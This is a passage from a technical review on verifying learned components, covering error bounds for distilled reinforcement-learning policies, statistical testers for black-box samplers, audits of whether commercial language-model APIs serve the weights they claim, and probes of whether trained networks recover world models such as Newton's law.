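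The small models may still be fairly accurate. Delgrange and colleagues also ran the distilled policies in the environments and compared the total discounted reward with the small models' predictions. The differences ranged from 0.04 for LunarLander to 4.3 for Pendulum, on a scale from −50 to 50. These measurements are good evidence about average reward from the usual starting points, but rare failures would hardly affect them.

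The discount makes the failure probabilities look small too. In Acrobot, failure means the arm has not reached its target when the episode ends, which by default happens after 500 steps. Even certain failure at that point would count as only 0.99^500 = 0.007. The 0.002 in the table is therefore a discounted value, not a failure rate of two in a thousand attempts. Raising γ towards 1 would remove this distortion but also make the bound grow without limit.

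### One policy and the states it visits

The guarantee covers the distilled policy, so the original network remains unverified. This matters little if the distilled policy performs as well, which it usually did in these tasks. Delgrange and colleagues found it laborious to distil policies that are very sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots.

L_P is an average over the states the distilled policy visits. A different policy would visit other states, so L_P can't support a search for a better policy in the small model. Distillation has a milder form of this problem, because the distilled policy can make a mistake and reach states the original policy never visited. Delgrange and colleagues sometimes let the distilled policy make some of the decisions while collecting training data, starting with half and reducing the share to zero.

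A learned model can also have a small average distance from the environment but a large distance in a rare, dangerous state. The bound for a single state is the average bound divided by the fraction of time the agent spends there, so it is 10,000 times larger for a state that occurs once in 10,000 steps. If the states are continuous, the agent typically spends no time at any exact state, so the bound there is infinite.

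For safety, the value that matters is often the one at the start of an episode. *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) bounds the error in that value by L_P times the average episode length, divided by 1 − γ. With L_P = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and episodes of 100 steps, the bound is 10.

### Joining policies room by room

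The 2024 study splits a large environment into rooms. For each exit direction, the agent learns a policy that leaves a room that way without hitting an obstacle. It learns these policies directly on the codes, at the same time as the small model, so no separate distillation is needed. Each time the agent enters a room, a planner decides which exit to take.

The planner uses an even smaller model, whose states are the doors through which the agent can enter a room. The entry door matters because an exit that is safe to reach from one door may be blocked from another. For each exit, the room's small model gives the discounted probability of reaching it. The planner can multiply these values along a route because i steps in one room and j in the next give a discount of γ^i × γ^j = γ^(i+j). If the values for two rooms are 0.9 and 0.8, the value of the route is 0.72.

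Each policy learns in a separate room, with starting positions the engineers choose. In the full building, the earlier rooms determine where the agent enters and where the moving obstacles are. Joined inference networks have a similar problem when earlier parts of a model change the prior. Delgrange and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the losses measured in separate rooms may be unrelated to the loss in the full building.

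They prove a bound for buildings in which the training starts cover every way of entering a room:

L_building ≤ L_entrance + (κ / c) × average L_room

L_entrance is the error in a learned model of how the agent enters rooms. The factor c is at most 1 and shrinks if the agent leaves or restarts rooms often. The factor κ is the largest ratio between how often a starting state occurs in training and in the building, raised to the power of the number of states. Even if that ratio were 1.1 and a room had only 400 states, κ would be 1.1^400, or about 4 × 10^16. So the theorem shows that the losses are connected, but it gives a usable number only if the two distributions of starting states are almost identical.

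The experiments used grids of 9 to 49 rooms, each with 20 × 20 cells. Obstacles moved between rooms and sometimes chased the agent, which lost a life when it hit one. The agent used the same four policies, one per direction, in every room. Their estimated transition losses were between 0.48 and 0.78.

| Rooms | Lives | Measured success rate | Predicted discounted value | Measured discounted value |
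|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| 25 | 3 | 0.49 | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.57 | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| 49 | 7 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.000006 |

This worked well as a way to build a controller for 9 and 25 rooms. An ordinary agent that tried to learn the nine-room task as a whole failed to reach the goal, even with three lives and extra rewards for getting closer. The predictions were much less successful. In four of the five cases, the predicted value was more than 20 times too high, though Delgrange and colleagues describe the measured values as close to the predicted ones. One possible reason is that the small models underestimate how long the journey takes. With nine rooms and three lives, the measured value fits a 70% success rate with journeys of about 420 steps. The predicted value would require journeys of at most about 83 steps, even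 if the agent always succeeded.

### A proposal to learn and verify together

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) sets out a research agenda that builds on this work. A foundation world model would be a lasting model that an agent reuses across tasks and checks as it learns. The agenda's four parts are at different stages.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
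|---|---|---|
| Rewards derived from formal specifications | A discounted logic whose goals agents can learn with statistical guarantees | Use in mainstream reinforcement learning |
| Verification during learning | Theorems on safe policy improvement for neural policies | Practical algorithms that use the world model to choose actions |
| Calibration of the model | Bounds like those above | Certificates that update as the policy changes |
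| New models written on the spot | Language models that write programs, and model checkers | A reliable loop that joins them |

Safe policy improvement keeps a set of models that fit the data and accepts a new policy only if it is at least as good as the old one under all of them. This resembles using the most cautious plausible theory. The established methods work for small state spaces and need a lot of data.

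In the last part, a language model would write a program in PRISM's language to describe an unfamiliar environment. A model checker would test the program against the specification and return counterexamples, which the language model would use to revise the program. Delgrange acknowledges that this is still difficult, partly because the programs may be inconsistent. Only observations can show whether the program describes the real environment.

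Calibration is supposed to provide that check. In one of Delgrange's examples, a delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe. Forklifts use the shortcut, but the robot has rarely been there. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has more data, which requires an error estimate for that particular route. The existing estimates average over everything the robot visits, and the shortcut barely affects the average until the robot starts using it.

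## Testing a black-box sampler against a reference distribution

Delgrange and colleagues could only overestimate the distance between their small models and the environment, because a run shows one next state at a time. If a component is itself a program, a tester can run it repeatedly on the same input and compare its outputs with a specified distribution, without access to its weights.

The specified distribution can come from a written model. Meel's slides *Distribution Testing and Probabilistic Programming* treat a discrete probabilistic program as a distribution over n-bit strings. The question is how many samples it takes to tell whether the component's distribution is within a given total variation distance of the specified one.

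### Two thresholds

An identity tester compares an unknown sampler with a known distribution. Bhattacharyya, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Self-Reducible Samplers*, define it for one input at a time, with an accept threshold ε, a larger reject threshold η and an error probability δ:

- If the distance is at most ε, the tester must accept with probability at least 1 − δ.
- If the distance is at least η, it must reject with probability at least 1 − δ.

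If the sampler's distance from the reference is between ε and η, either answer is acceptable. Without this gap, no fixed number of samples would be enough. Suppose the reference is a fair coin. A coin that lands heads with probability 0.55 is at distance 0.05 from it, and one with probability 0.65 is at distance 0.15. About 740 flips are enough to tell these two coins apart with 95% confidence. For probabilities of 0.599 and 0.601, the same calculation gives 1.8 million flips, and the number grows without limit as ε and η approach each other.

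### The cost of plain sampling

Unlike a coin, a component may have an enormous number of possible outputs. As Adar (2025) recounts in *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples*, testing whether a distribution over N outcomes is uniform takes about √N / η² samples.

The square root arises because the tester has to wait for repeats. Suppose the reference is uniform over all N = 2^100 strings of 100 bits, and the sampler draws uniformly from only half of them, chosen in a way the tester does not know. The distance between the two distributions is 0.5, but a short list of samples from either one looks random and is unlikely to contain repeats. The tester can distinguish them only because the faulty sampler repeats itself sooner. Repeats become likely only after about √N samples, just as a shared birthday becomes likely in a group of 23 people.

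For 100-bit outputs, N is about 10^30 and √N is about 10^15. With η = 0.1, the tester needs about 10^17 samples, which would take more than 3,000 years at a million samples per second.

Harder versions of the problem require even more samples. In closeness testing, the reference is also available only through samples. *On Scalable Testing of Samplers* (Pote and Meel, 2023) cites a lower bound for this case that grows as N^(2/3). Estimating the distance between two such distributions takes about N / log N samples, according to a result cited in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026).

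| Task | Growth with N | For 100-bit outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Tell an exact match with a known distribution from a large distance | √N | 10^15 |
| The same, with samples from both distributions | N^(2/3) | 10^20 |
| Estimate the distance, with samples from both | N / log N | 10^28 |

A trained network will almost never match its reference distribution exactly, so the task is usually to estimate the distance between them. Plain sampling is impractical for this unless the outputs are very short.

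### Choosing between two outcomes

Conditional sampling avoids this problem by restricting the sampler to a chosen set of outcomes. The sampler must return each outcome in the set with its original probability divided by the total probability of the set.

To test the sampler that produces only half of all 100-bit strings, we draw one string from it and another uniformly at random, then restrict the sampler to these two. A correct sampler would return each string half the time. But there is a one-half probability that the faulty sampler never produces the random string, in which case it returns its own string every time. A correct sampler would return its own string ten times in a row with probability 1/1,024, so that result would be suspicious. Testing five such pairs, with ten picks each, detects the fault 97% of the time.

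Chakraborty and Meel (2019), in *On Testing of Uniform Samplers*, turned this idea into a practical tester called Barbarik. It tests programs that take a logical formula over yes-or-no variables and return a random solution. Such programs can also do Bayesian inference, with the formula as the evidence and weights on the solutions as the prior. Barbarik works in three steps:

1. Draw one solution from the sampler under test and one from a trusted uniform sampler.
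2. Write a new formula, similar in structure to the original, that allows only these two solutions.
3. Run the sampler on the new formula many times and check whether it picks both about equally often.

The number of samples grows roughly as 1/(η − ε)⁴ and does not depend on N. In the experiments, Barbarik accepted one sampler as uniform and showed that two others were not.

*On Testing of Samplers* (Meel, Pote and Chakraborty, 2020) explains a limit of this guarantee. Barbarik has to accept a sampler only if the probability of every solution is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the correct one. This is much stricter than requiring a small total variation distance. A sampler that never returns one of the solutions fails the condition, even if that solution should appear only once in a billion runs.

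The proof that Barbarik rejects bad samplers also assumes "subquery consistency", meaning that the sampler treats the new formula as a restriction of the original one. Nobody knows how to test this. A sampler could be badly biased among a trillion solutions but fair between two, perhaps because it can list both, and Barbarik would then accept it. So if the assumption is wrong, Barbarik will probably err by accepting a bad sampler, which is more dangerous in safety work than rejecting a good one.

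### Sorting outcomes by probability

Meel and colleagues extended the method to non-uniform reference distributions with a second tester, Barbarik2. The number of samples it needs grows with the square of the ratio between the probabilities of the most and least likely solutions. A ratio of 1,000 makes this factor a million, and the ratio can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

Pote and Meel avoid this with Barbarik3, which first sorts outcomes into buckets. One bucket holds outcomes whose reference probability is between 1/2 and 1, the next those between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on. For 100-bit outputs and η = 0.9, there are 107 such buckets, plus one for everything rarer. The test then has two stages:

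1. Draw outcomes from the reference and the sampler, look up each one's reference probability, and count how many fall into each bucket. If the two sets of counts differ too much, reject.
2. Otherwise, take an outcome from the reference and one from the sampler that fall into the same bucket, and restrict the sampler to this pair. If it picks the reference's outcome too rarely, reject.

The first stage is feasible because it compares about a hundred buckets instead of 10^30 outcomes. In the second stage, neither outcome can be more than twice as likely as the other under the reference, so a modest number of picks is enough. For example, if the reference's outcome is 1.5 times as likely as the other, a correct sampler should pick it 60% of the time.

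Barbarik3 needs more from the reference than Barbarik did, because the reference must provide exact probabilities as well as samples. From the sampler, it needs ordinary samples and choices between pairs. Up to logarithmic factors in the thresholds and δ, the number of queries is:

√n log n / (η³(η − 11.6ε)) + n / η²

Pote and Meel tested a fast sampler without guarantees on 87 problems from a public collection, with a limit of 100 million samples and 16 hours for each problem. The tester Barbarik3 finished on all 87, while Barbarik2 finished on 16. A problem with 55 variables took 125,000 samples.

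However, these tests used η = 0.9 and δ = 0.2. A sampler at distance 0.85 from the reference could pass, and each answer could be wrong with probability up to 0.2. On one problem with seven variables, Barbarik2 accepted the sampler after 24 million samples and Barbarik3 rejected it after 30,000. The guarantees allow both answers if the sampler's distance from the reference was between the two thresholds. Finer tests need far more samples. With n = 100, η = 0.01 and ε close to zero, the first term of the formula alone is several billion.

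A sampler that takes a formula as input is easy to restrict to two named outputs, but most neural networks have no such input. For instance, an image generator usually has no way to request one of two particular images with the correct relative probabilities.

### Continuing from a fixed prefix

A weaker form of conditioning fixes only part of the output. *Property Testing of Joint Distributions using Conditional Samples* (2017) introduced subcube conditioning, which restricts each position of a string separately. Bhattacharyya and colleagues use a special case in which the first few bits are fixed and the sampler produces the rest. This special case suits self-reducible samplers, because fixing the first bits leaves another instance of the same problem.

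Their algorithm, CubeProbeEst, estimates the distance in three steps:

1. Draw a set of strings from the sampler.
2. Estimate the sampler's probability P(x) for each string x. At each position, fix the preceding bits, run the sampler repeatedly and count how often the next bit matches x. Multiply the resulting frequencies.
3. Compare P(x) with the reference probability Q(x), and average max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x)) over the strings.

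With exact probabilities, the expected value of this average is the total variation distance. Suppose the bits of a three-bit string have estimated frequencies of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, so P(x) is their product, 0.36. If Q(x) is 0.27, the string contributes 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 to the average. Strings that the sampler produces too rarely contribute nothing, but the total excess probability on the other strings equals the total variation distance.

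The algorithm needs about n²/ζ⁴ samples, up to logarithmic factors, to estimate the distance to within ζ. The errors at different positions partly cancel, so each frequency needs a relative accuracy of about ζ/√n. That takes n/ζ² runs at each of n positions, or n²/ζ² runs per string, and the algorithm needs about 1/ζ² strings. For 100-bit strings and ζ = 0.1, this comes to 10^8 samples, up to the same logarithmic factors. To turn the estimate into a tester, one sets ζ to half the gap between the thresholds and rejects if the estimated distance is above their midpoint.

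Bhattacharyya and colleagues tried this on three samplers that put tasks in a random order while respecting rules about which must come before which. The reference was the uniform distribution over all permitted orders. In the 13 cases they list, the outputs had 11 to 41 bits, and the algorithm used between 3.4 and 48 million samples. Counting outcomes would have given the same accuracy with only about 23,000 samples for 11 bits, but would have taken more than 10^13 for 41 bits.

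They conclude that one of the samplers was the closest to uniform, with the smallest estimated distance in 69 of 90 cases. The guarantee does not support a ranking this fine, because it allows an error of 0.3 in each estimate and none of the listed estimates exceeds 0.33. The actual errors may well have been smaller, but the theorem does not prove that they were.

### Language models as samplers

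An autoregressive network can continue from any prefix, so it offers the access that CubeProbeEst needs. Price and colleagues describe prefix sampling as a natural model of access to commercial language models. To test a model this way, the user must be able to supply the beginning of its answer.

They estimate the distance between two such models without knowing either in advance. For sequences of n tokens, with at most K possible tokens at each position, this takes about n²K/ζ² queries. With 500 tokens, K = 20 and ζ = 0.1, that is 500 million queries, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. It is not known whether the n² can be reduced. Adar proves that estimating the probability of even a single string from prefix samples requires a number of samples proportional to n², so a method that needs fewer queries would have to avoid that step.

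If both models also report their exact next-token probabilities, the task becomes easy. One draws sequences from one model, computes each sequence's probability under both, and averages the same quantity as in CubeProbeEst. The number of sequences needed is:

ln(2/δ) / (2ζ²)

For ζ = 0.1 and 95% confidence, this requires 185 sequences, whatever their length. Knowing the density therefore reduces the number of sequences needed by a factor of thousands, though reported probabilities are often noisy. For 500-token answers, Price and colleagues measured a distance of 0.586 between two programs running the same weights, so even a correctly served model can fail a strict test.

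### Auditing commercial services

Many companies sell access to language models whose weights are public. A company may compress the weights to save money or add a hidden watermark to the text, and customers see only the answers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) test whether the answers from such a service follow the same distribution as answers generated with the published weights.

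They collect answers to the same prompts from the service and from their own copy of the model. For any two answers to a prompt, they count the positions at which the tokens agree. The test statistic is a maximum mean discrepancy, the measure that Schmitt and colleagues' alarm also uses:

agreement within the reference + agreement within the service − 2 × agreement between the two

Each term is an average over pairs of answers. Suppose each answer is a single word, "yes" or "no", and the reference gives "yes" with probability 0.9 and the service with probability 0.7. The average is 0.82 for two reference answers, 0.58 for two service answers and 0.66 for one of each, so the statistic is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. The test judges whether a value is too large to be chance by comparing it with values from pairs of samples that both come from the reference.

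With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test detected known changes, such as compressed weights and watermarks, with a median probability of 77.4% at a false alarm rate of 5%. It was much less likely to detect a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

The test needs so few samples because its statistic compares only how often each token appears at each position, and ignores how tokens combine, which is most of the distribution. Suppose one model answers AA or BB with equal probability, and another answers AA, AB, BA or BB with equal probability. Their total variation distance is 0.5, but the statistic is 0 on average, so no number of samples would reveal the difference. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the measure cannot separate all distributions, but argue that it works well for the changes providers are likely to make.

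An audit in summer 2024 covered 31 services from nine companies and four of Meta's Llama models. A service passed if its outputs matched either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version of the weights. Eleven services, or 35%, returned a different distribution. One company's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published model as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. A difference does not necessarily mean worse answers, since the test statistic was only moderately correlated with differences in accuracy on coding problems. The test also misses some changes, so some of the other 20 services may have differed too.

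### Later tests and evasion

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers dishonest providers, who could recognise test questions or answer only some requests with a cheaper model. If a provider uses the cheaper model for a random 10% of requests, the total variation distance from the reference distribution is at most 0.1, however bad that model is. Price and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that Gao and colleagues' test is less effective against partial replacement and lower numerical precision.

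Newer tests use ordinary prompts, which are harder to recognise as tests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one answer per prompt from the service and ranks it among answers from a local copy of the model. If the service runs the claimed model, all ranks are equally likely, as in simulation-based calibration. The test detected partial replacement by a compressed model more often than earlier methods. *API-TAIL* (2026) instead calculates how probable each answer is under the claimed model, so it does not need to generate reference answers for each prompt.

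Another approach is to make N small. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes prompts that request a choice from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Plain sampling works for a dozen outcomes, and models differ in which ones they choose most often. But a match on these short answers is only indirect evidence about long ones, and a provider could learn to recognise the prompts.

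Services also change over time. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One provider's public changelog confirmed that requests for one Mistral model had started going to an entirely different one.

### What a pass means

A pass is evidence that, on the input tested, the sampler's distance from the reference is below η, and so is its error in the probability of any harmful event. Making η small enough for rare harms takes many samples. Even with exact probabilities, estimating the distance to within one in a million takes about 1.8 trillion sequences. Counting harmful outputs directly takes far fewer, about three million samples if none is harmful. But a closeness test covers every possible event at once, including harms that nobody thought to count.

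The result also depends on the reference. *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (2025) criticises Barbarik because its verdicts are unreliable if the trusted sampler is not uniform.

The confidence level applies to each test separately. Someone who tests 300 inputs with δ = 0.05 should expect up to 15 wrong verdicts. Lowering δ to 0.0001 reduces that limit to 0.03 and, with exact probabilities, requires only 2.7 times as many sequences per input.

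These results apply only to the inputs tested. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, Fireworks AI's version of Llama-3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia passages but failed on coding problems and general instructions. Testing randomly chosen inputs allows a limited generalisation. As with the 300 error-free images in the taxiing example, 300 passes with δ = 0.0001 limit the share of inputs on which the sampler is η-far from the reference to about 1%. This limit holds only for inputs from the same source, and the rest of the model may supply different ones.

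## A planetary-orbit model tested against Newton's law

A distance test compares a component's outputs with those of a reference, but two components can agree on every output in the test and still follow different rules. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give the example of an object that circles a fixed centre at distance 1 and speed 1. The pull towards the centre at distance r could be 1/r², as in Newton's law of gravity, or r, as with a spring. Both pulls equal 1 at distance 1, so both laws produce the same circular orbit, and even an endless, perfect recording of it cannot show which law applies. But if someone releases the object from rest at distance 2, the initial pull is 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second.

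On the circular orbit, the distance between the two laws is zero. But if another part of the model describes a thruster that pushes the object outwards, the two laws predict different motion.

The thruster model needs the state from the orbit model, which is everything about the past that affects the future. For a planet, this means the positions, velocities and masses. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar et al., 2025) defines a "belief state" as a summary of a history that predicts the future as well as the whole history does. The parts of a formal model pass such summaries to each other. A network that takes whole histories as input can replace one of these parts only if it treats histories with the same state alike.

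### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested this with taxi routes in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They took real pickup and drop-off points in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gives the origin, the destination and then a list of directions such as "north". Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters learned to predict the next direction. The state consists of the current intersection and the destination.

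If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. The compression score is the share of such pairs for which the network accepts the same continuations. The network accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 0.01. A second score, distinction recall, uses pairs of routes with different states. It takes the continuations that are legal in only one of the two states and measures the share that the network also accepts in only that state.

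| Training routes | Legal next directions | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with random traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Almost every predicted direction was legal, but even the best network treated half of the equivalent pairs differently. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the routes this network generated, and it had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map was much more accurate, so occasional random errors do not explain the result.

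In practice, detours made the network trained on shortest paths much less reliable. It normally produced a valid route 99% of the time, but this fell to 69% when random legal turns replaced 1% of its directions, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. The network trained on random walks still produced a valid route 97% of the time when half of its directions were replaced, presumably because its training data contained many odd routes.

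Vafa and colleagues prove that a network whose next steps are exactly right after every possible history also has the right states. Next steps that are only nearly right guarantee much less about its states. In one of their examples, two players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

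A distance test on complete games would catch this program, because the program would eventually overfill a column. The test would be less likely to catch the taxi networks' failures, which occur after detours that ordinary test routes rarely include.

### How the inductive bias probe works

The taxi tests examine a network on the task it learned in training. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, instead examine how a trained network generalises when it learns a new task from a few examples. They call the method an inductive bias probe. Like the credence test for learned causal models, it needs a candidate world model that people have written down. It has five steps:

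1. Choose a candidate that assigns a state to every input sequence.
2. Make a small dataset in which the answer depends only on the state. For a board game, give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and use that label for every game that reaches the position.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on the dataset, which means training it a little further.
4. Record the copy's answers for inputs outside the dataset.
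5. Repeat with new labels. In the experiments there were 100 datasets of 100 examples each.

A position without a label in the dataset has no correct output. But if the network generalises according to the candidate's states, its outputs should always match for two games that reach the same position, and should often differ across the 100 datasets for two games that reach different positions. Each property has its own score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that always outputs 1 scores 1 for treating equal states alike and 0 for telling different states apart. Random outputs score 0 on the first and 1 on the second.

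Planets rarely have exactly the same state, so the probe checks whether the network's answers for two inputs are as similar as those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state.

### The orbit experiment

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets obeying Newton's laws. They turned positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins, then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Compared with a rule that repeats the last position, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

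The probe fine-tuned the network on answers that were linear functions of the planets' states. Afterward, the network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

A second test used the gravitational force, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r² for a planet and a star with masses m₁ and m₂ a distance r apart. The researchers fine-tuned the network on the true force vectors at 1% of the points in our solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and ran symbolic regression on five random samples of its predictions. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits the data.

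| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the formulas do not contain the distance. The control was a simple method that received the true states and based each prediction on the two most similar labelled examples. Symbolic regression then recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so the data were sufficient for a learner that already had the state.

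Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That conclusion goes too far, because a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions and the samples came at random from the same test set. The formulas probably differ because no short formula fits the network's predictions well, so the search returns a different poor fit each time.

They also ran a small test on three general-purpose language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that those ten values were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other positions were poor.

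In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.7, did better on a different task. It had 16 rounds to experiment in a simulated two-dimensional world with gravity, then wrote a program in which the attraction falls as 1/r, the two-dimensional counterpart of Newton's law. People can read this law directly in the program, so they don't need a probe to find it.

### Positions on a line and on a board

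The other two domains were the board game Othello and an agent moving along a line with up to five positions. The five types of network predicted legal moves over 99% of the time in Othello and 100% of the time on the line, but their probe scores were much lower.

| Network | Line: equal states alike | Line: different states apart | Othello: equal states alike | Othello: different states apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
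| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The scores for the line are for five positions. With only two or three positions, they were higher.

In Othello, the networks seem to group boards by their legal next moves. The transformer scored 0.46 at telling apart different boards with the same legal moves, and 0.63 at telling apart boards whose legal moves differ. This makes sense because training on next moves does little to make a network track discs that do not affect those moves.

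However, the probe scores do not always reflect the useful things a network has learned in training. A transformer with random initial weights scored 0.84 for telling different Othello boards apart, higher than the trained one. Yet when both learned to identify which colour had more discs, the trained transformer was right 96% of the time and the other 75%. Across three tasks of this kind, the correlation between probe scores and performance ranged from 0.46 to 0.97.

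### Whether fine-tuning destroys the evidence

The probe changes the network's weights, and Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) that this can erase what the network had learned. They repeated the orbit experiment but kept the weights fixed, training only a linear formula to read the force from the network's internal activations. On 50 test sets unlike the training data, the formula's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05, and the deeper layers had lost information about speed and distance.

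They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This criticism applies to the test on our solar system, but Vafa and colleagues say they used stars of many different masses for the test that produced the five formulas.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues found that a linear readout of the energy had an average error of 140% in a simulated supernova, where the original network predicted badly. Full fine-tuning reduced this error to 18%, presumably by teaching the network to predict the energy.

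A good readout is limited evidence, because a network can contain information that its predictions do not use consistently. In the taxi study, a linear readout found the current intersection at least 91% of the time, even in networks that treated nearly all equivalent routes differently. The force readout also had an average error of 24.5%. Symbolic regression on its output found a 1/r² term plus a leftover term, whereas Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by the masses. A formal model could use such a readout to pass the force to another part, but it would have to allow for a large error.

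### A network that learned Kepler's model

The probe's result also depends on which candidate and tasks people choose. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the candidate must be specified in advance. A network that fails the test for Newton's law may have learned a different but coherent model.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found such a case. It first traced part of the original failure to the 7,000 bins. The network learns a separate list of numbers for each bin, so before training, the lists for neighbouring positions are as unrelated as those for distant ones. Even after training, a linear readout of the coordinates from these lists had an R² of only 0.86, which makes distances hard to calculate.

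They then trained smaller networks on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs to make long predictions stable. The number of past positions given to a network determined what it learned. With 100 positions, the network resembled Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses. A linear readout recovered the shape of the ellipse with an R² of 0.998, but the R² for the force was only about 0.9. With two positions, the network resembled Newton's description in terms of force, and the readout had an R² of 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

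The Keplerian network also predicted distant positions more accurately, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. So a predictor can be useful without containing the force law, and may even be better without it. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Keyon Vafa had already pointed out that Kepler's and Newton's models worked equally well on one task, but Newton's ideas carried over to new tasks. An ellipse fitted to past positions is enough to predict where a planet will be next year. But it gives the wrong answer for a spacecraft once a thruster fires, and a proof about the spacecraft has to cover that case.

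### Newer and larger models

Several groups have tried to make networks learn better states. Teoh and colleagues trained a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. This raised the compression score on the taxi routes to 0.71. All the networks they compared, including those with ordinary training, predicted legal next directions 100% of the time.

Predicting several tokens at once also helps, but it can merge states that should stay separate. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) show this in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* with two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. Because C and D both lead to E, training on two steps at a time also strengthened a direct step from A to D, which does not exist. Their remedy ties the predicted internal states to those the network reaches along the route.

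Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested learned models that agents use for control. They call a model faithful if encoding a state and moving one step ahead give the same result in either order, as in Baltieri and colleagues' definition of one system modelling another, and if different states have different codes. None of the three systems they tested, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel, was faithful when it learned from images, even on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, where predictions drifted away from the real motion within 0.6 seconds. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 still earned high rewards, so an agent's success is poor evidence that its internal model is accurate enough for a proof.

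The most encouraging results come from large video generators. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, fine-tuned six of them on 5,206 simulated videos of lamps hanging from a ceiling during earthquakes. A real pendulum's period increases with the width of its swing and is 7.1% longer at 60° than at 10°. This effect accounted for under 1% of the squared displacement in the training videos, yet five of the six generators reproduced it. When the shaking changed halfway through a video in ways absent from training, the best generator, Wan, followed the change accurately in 60 of 63 cases.

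Four of these five generators needed two seconds of motion as input. Given only a still image of a lamp released at 60°, Wan made it swing in three of four attempts. In another generator's video, the lamp hung motionless in mid-air. That generator had learned how pendulums swing but could not infer the lamp's state from one image. All of these tests had the generators produce more video, the same kind of output as in training. Vafa and colleagues asked their model for a new quantity, the force, which is closer to what another part of a formal model would need.

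## Random seeds, numerical noise and the meaning of a trained network

The tests of orbit models and video generators examined particular trained networks. Retraining a network with the same code and data produces different weights, and the new network may behave differently. Even the same weights can produce different outputs on another computer. In a proof, "the trained network" could therefore mean a file of weights, a program that runs them on a particular machine, or any network the training procedure might have produced.

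Trainings differ mainly because of the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training data.

### Networks that tie on the ordinary test

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many networks that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Those networks can still behave differently on other data, and their held-out scores give no reason to prefer one of them.

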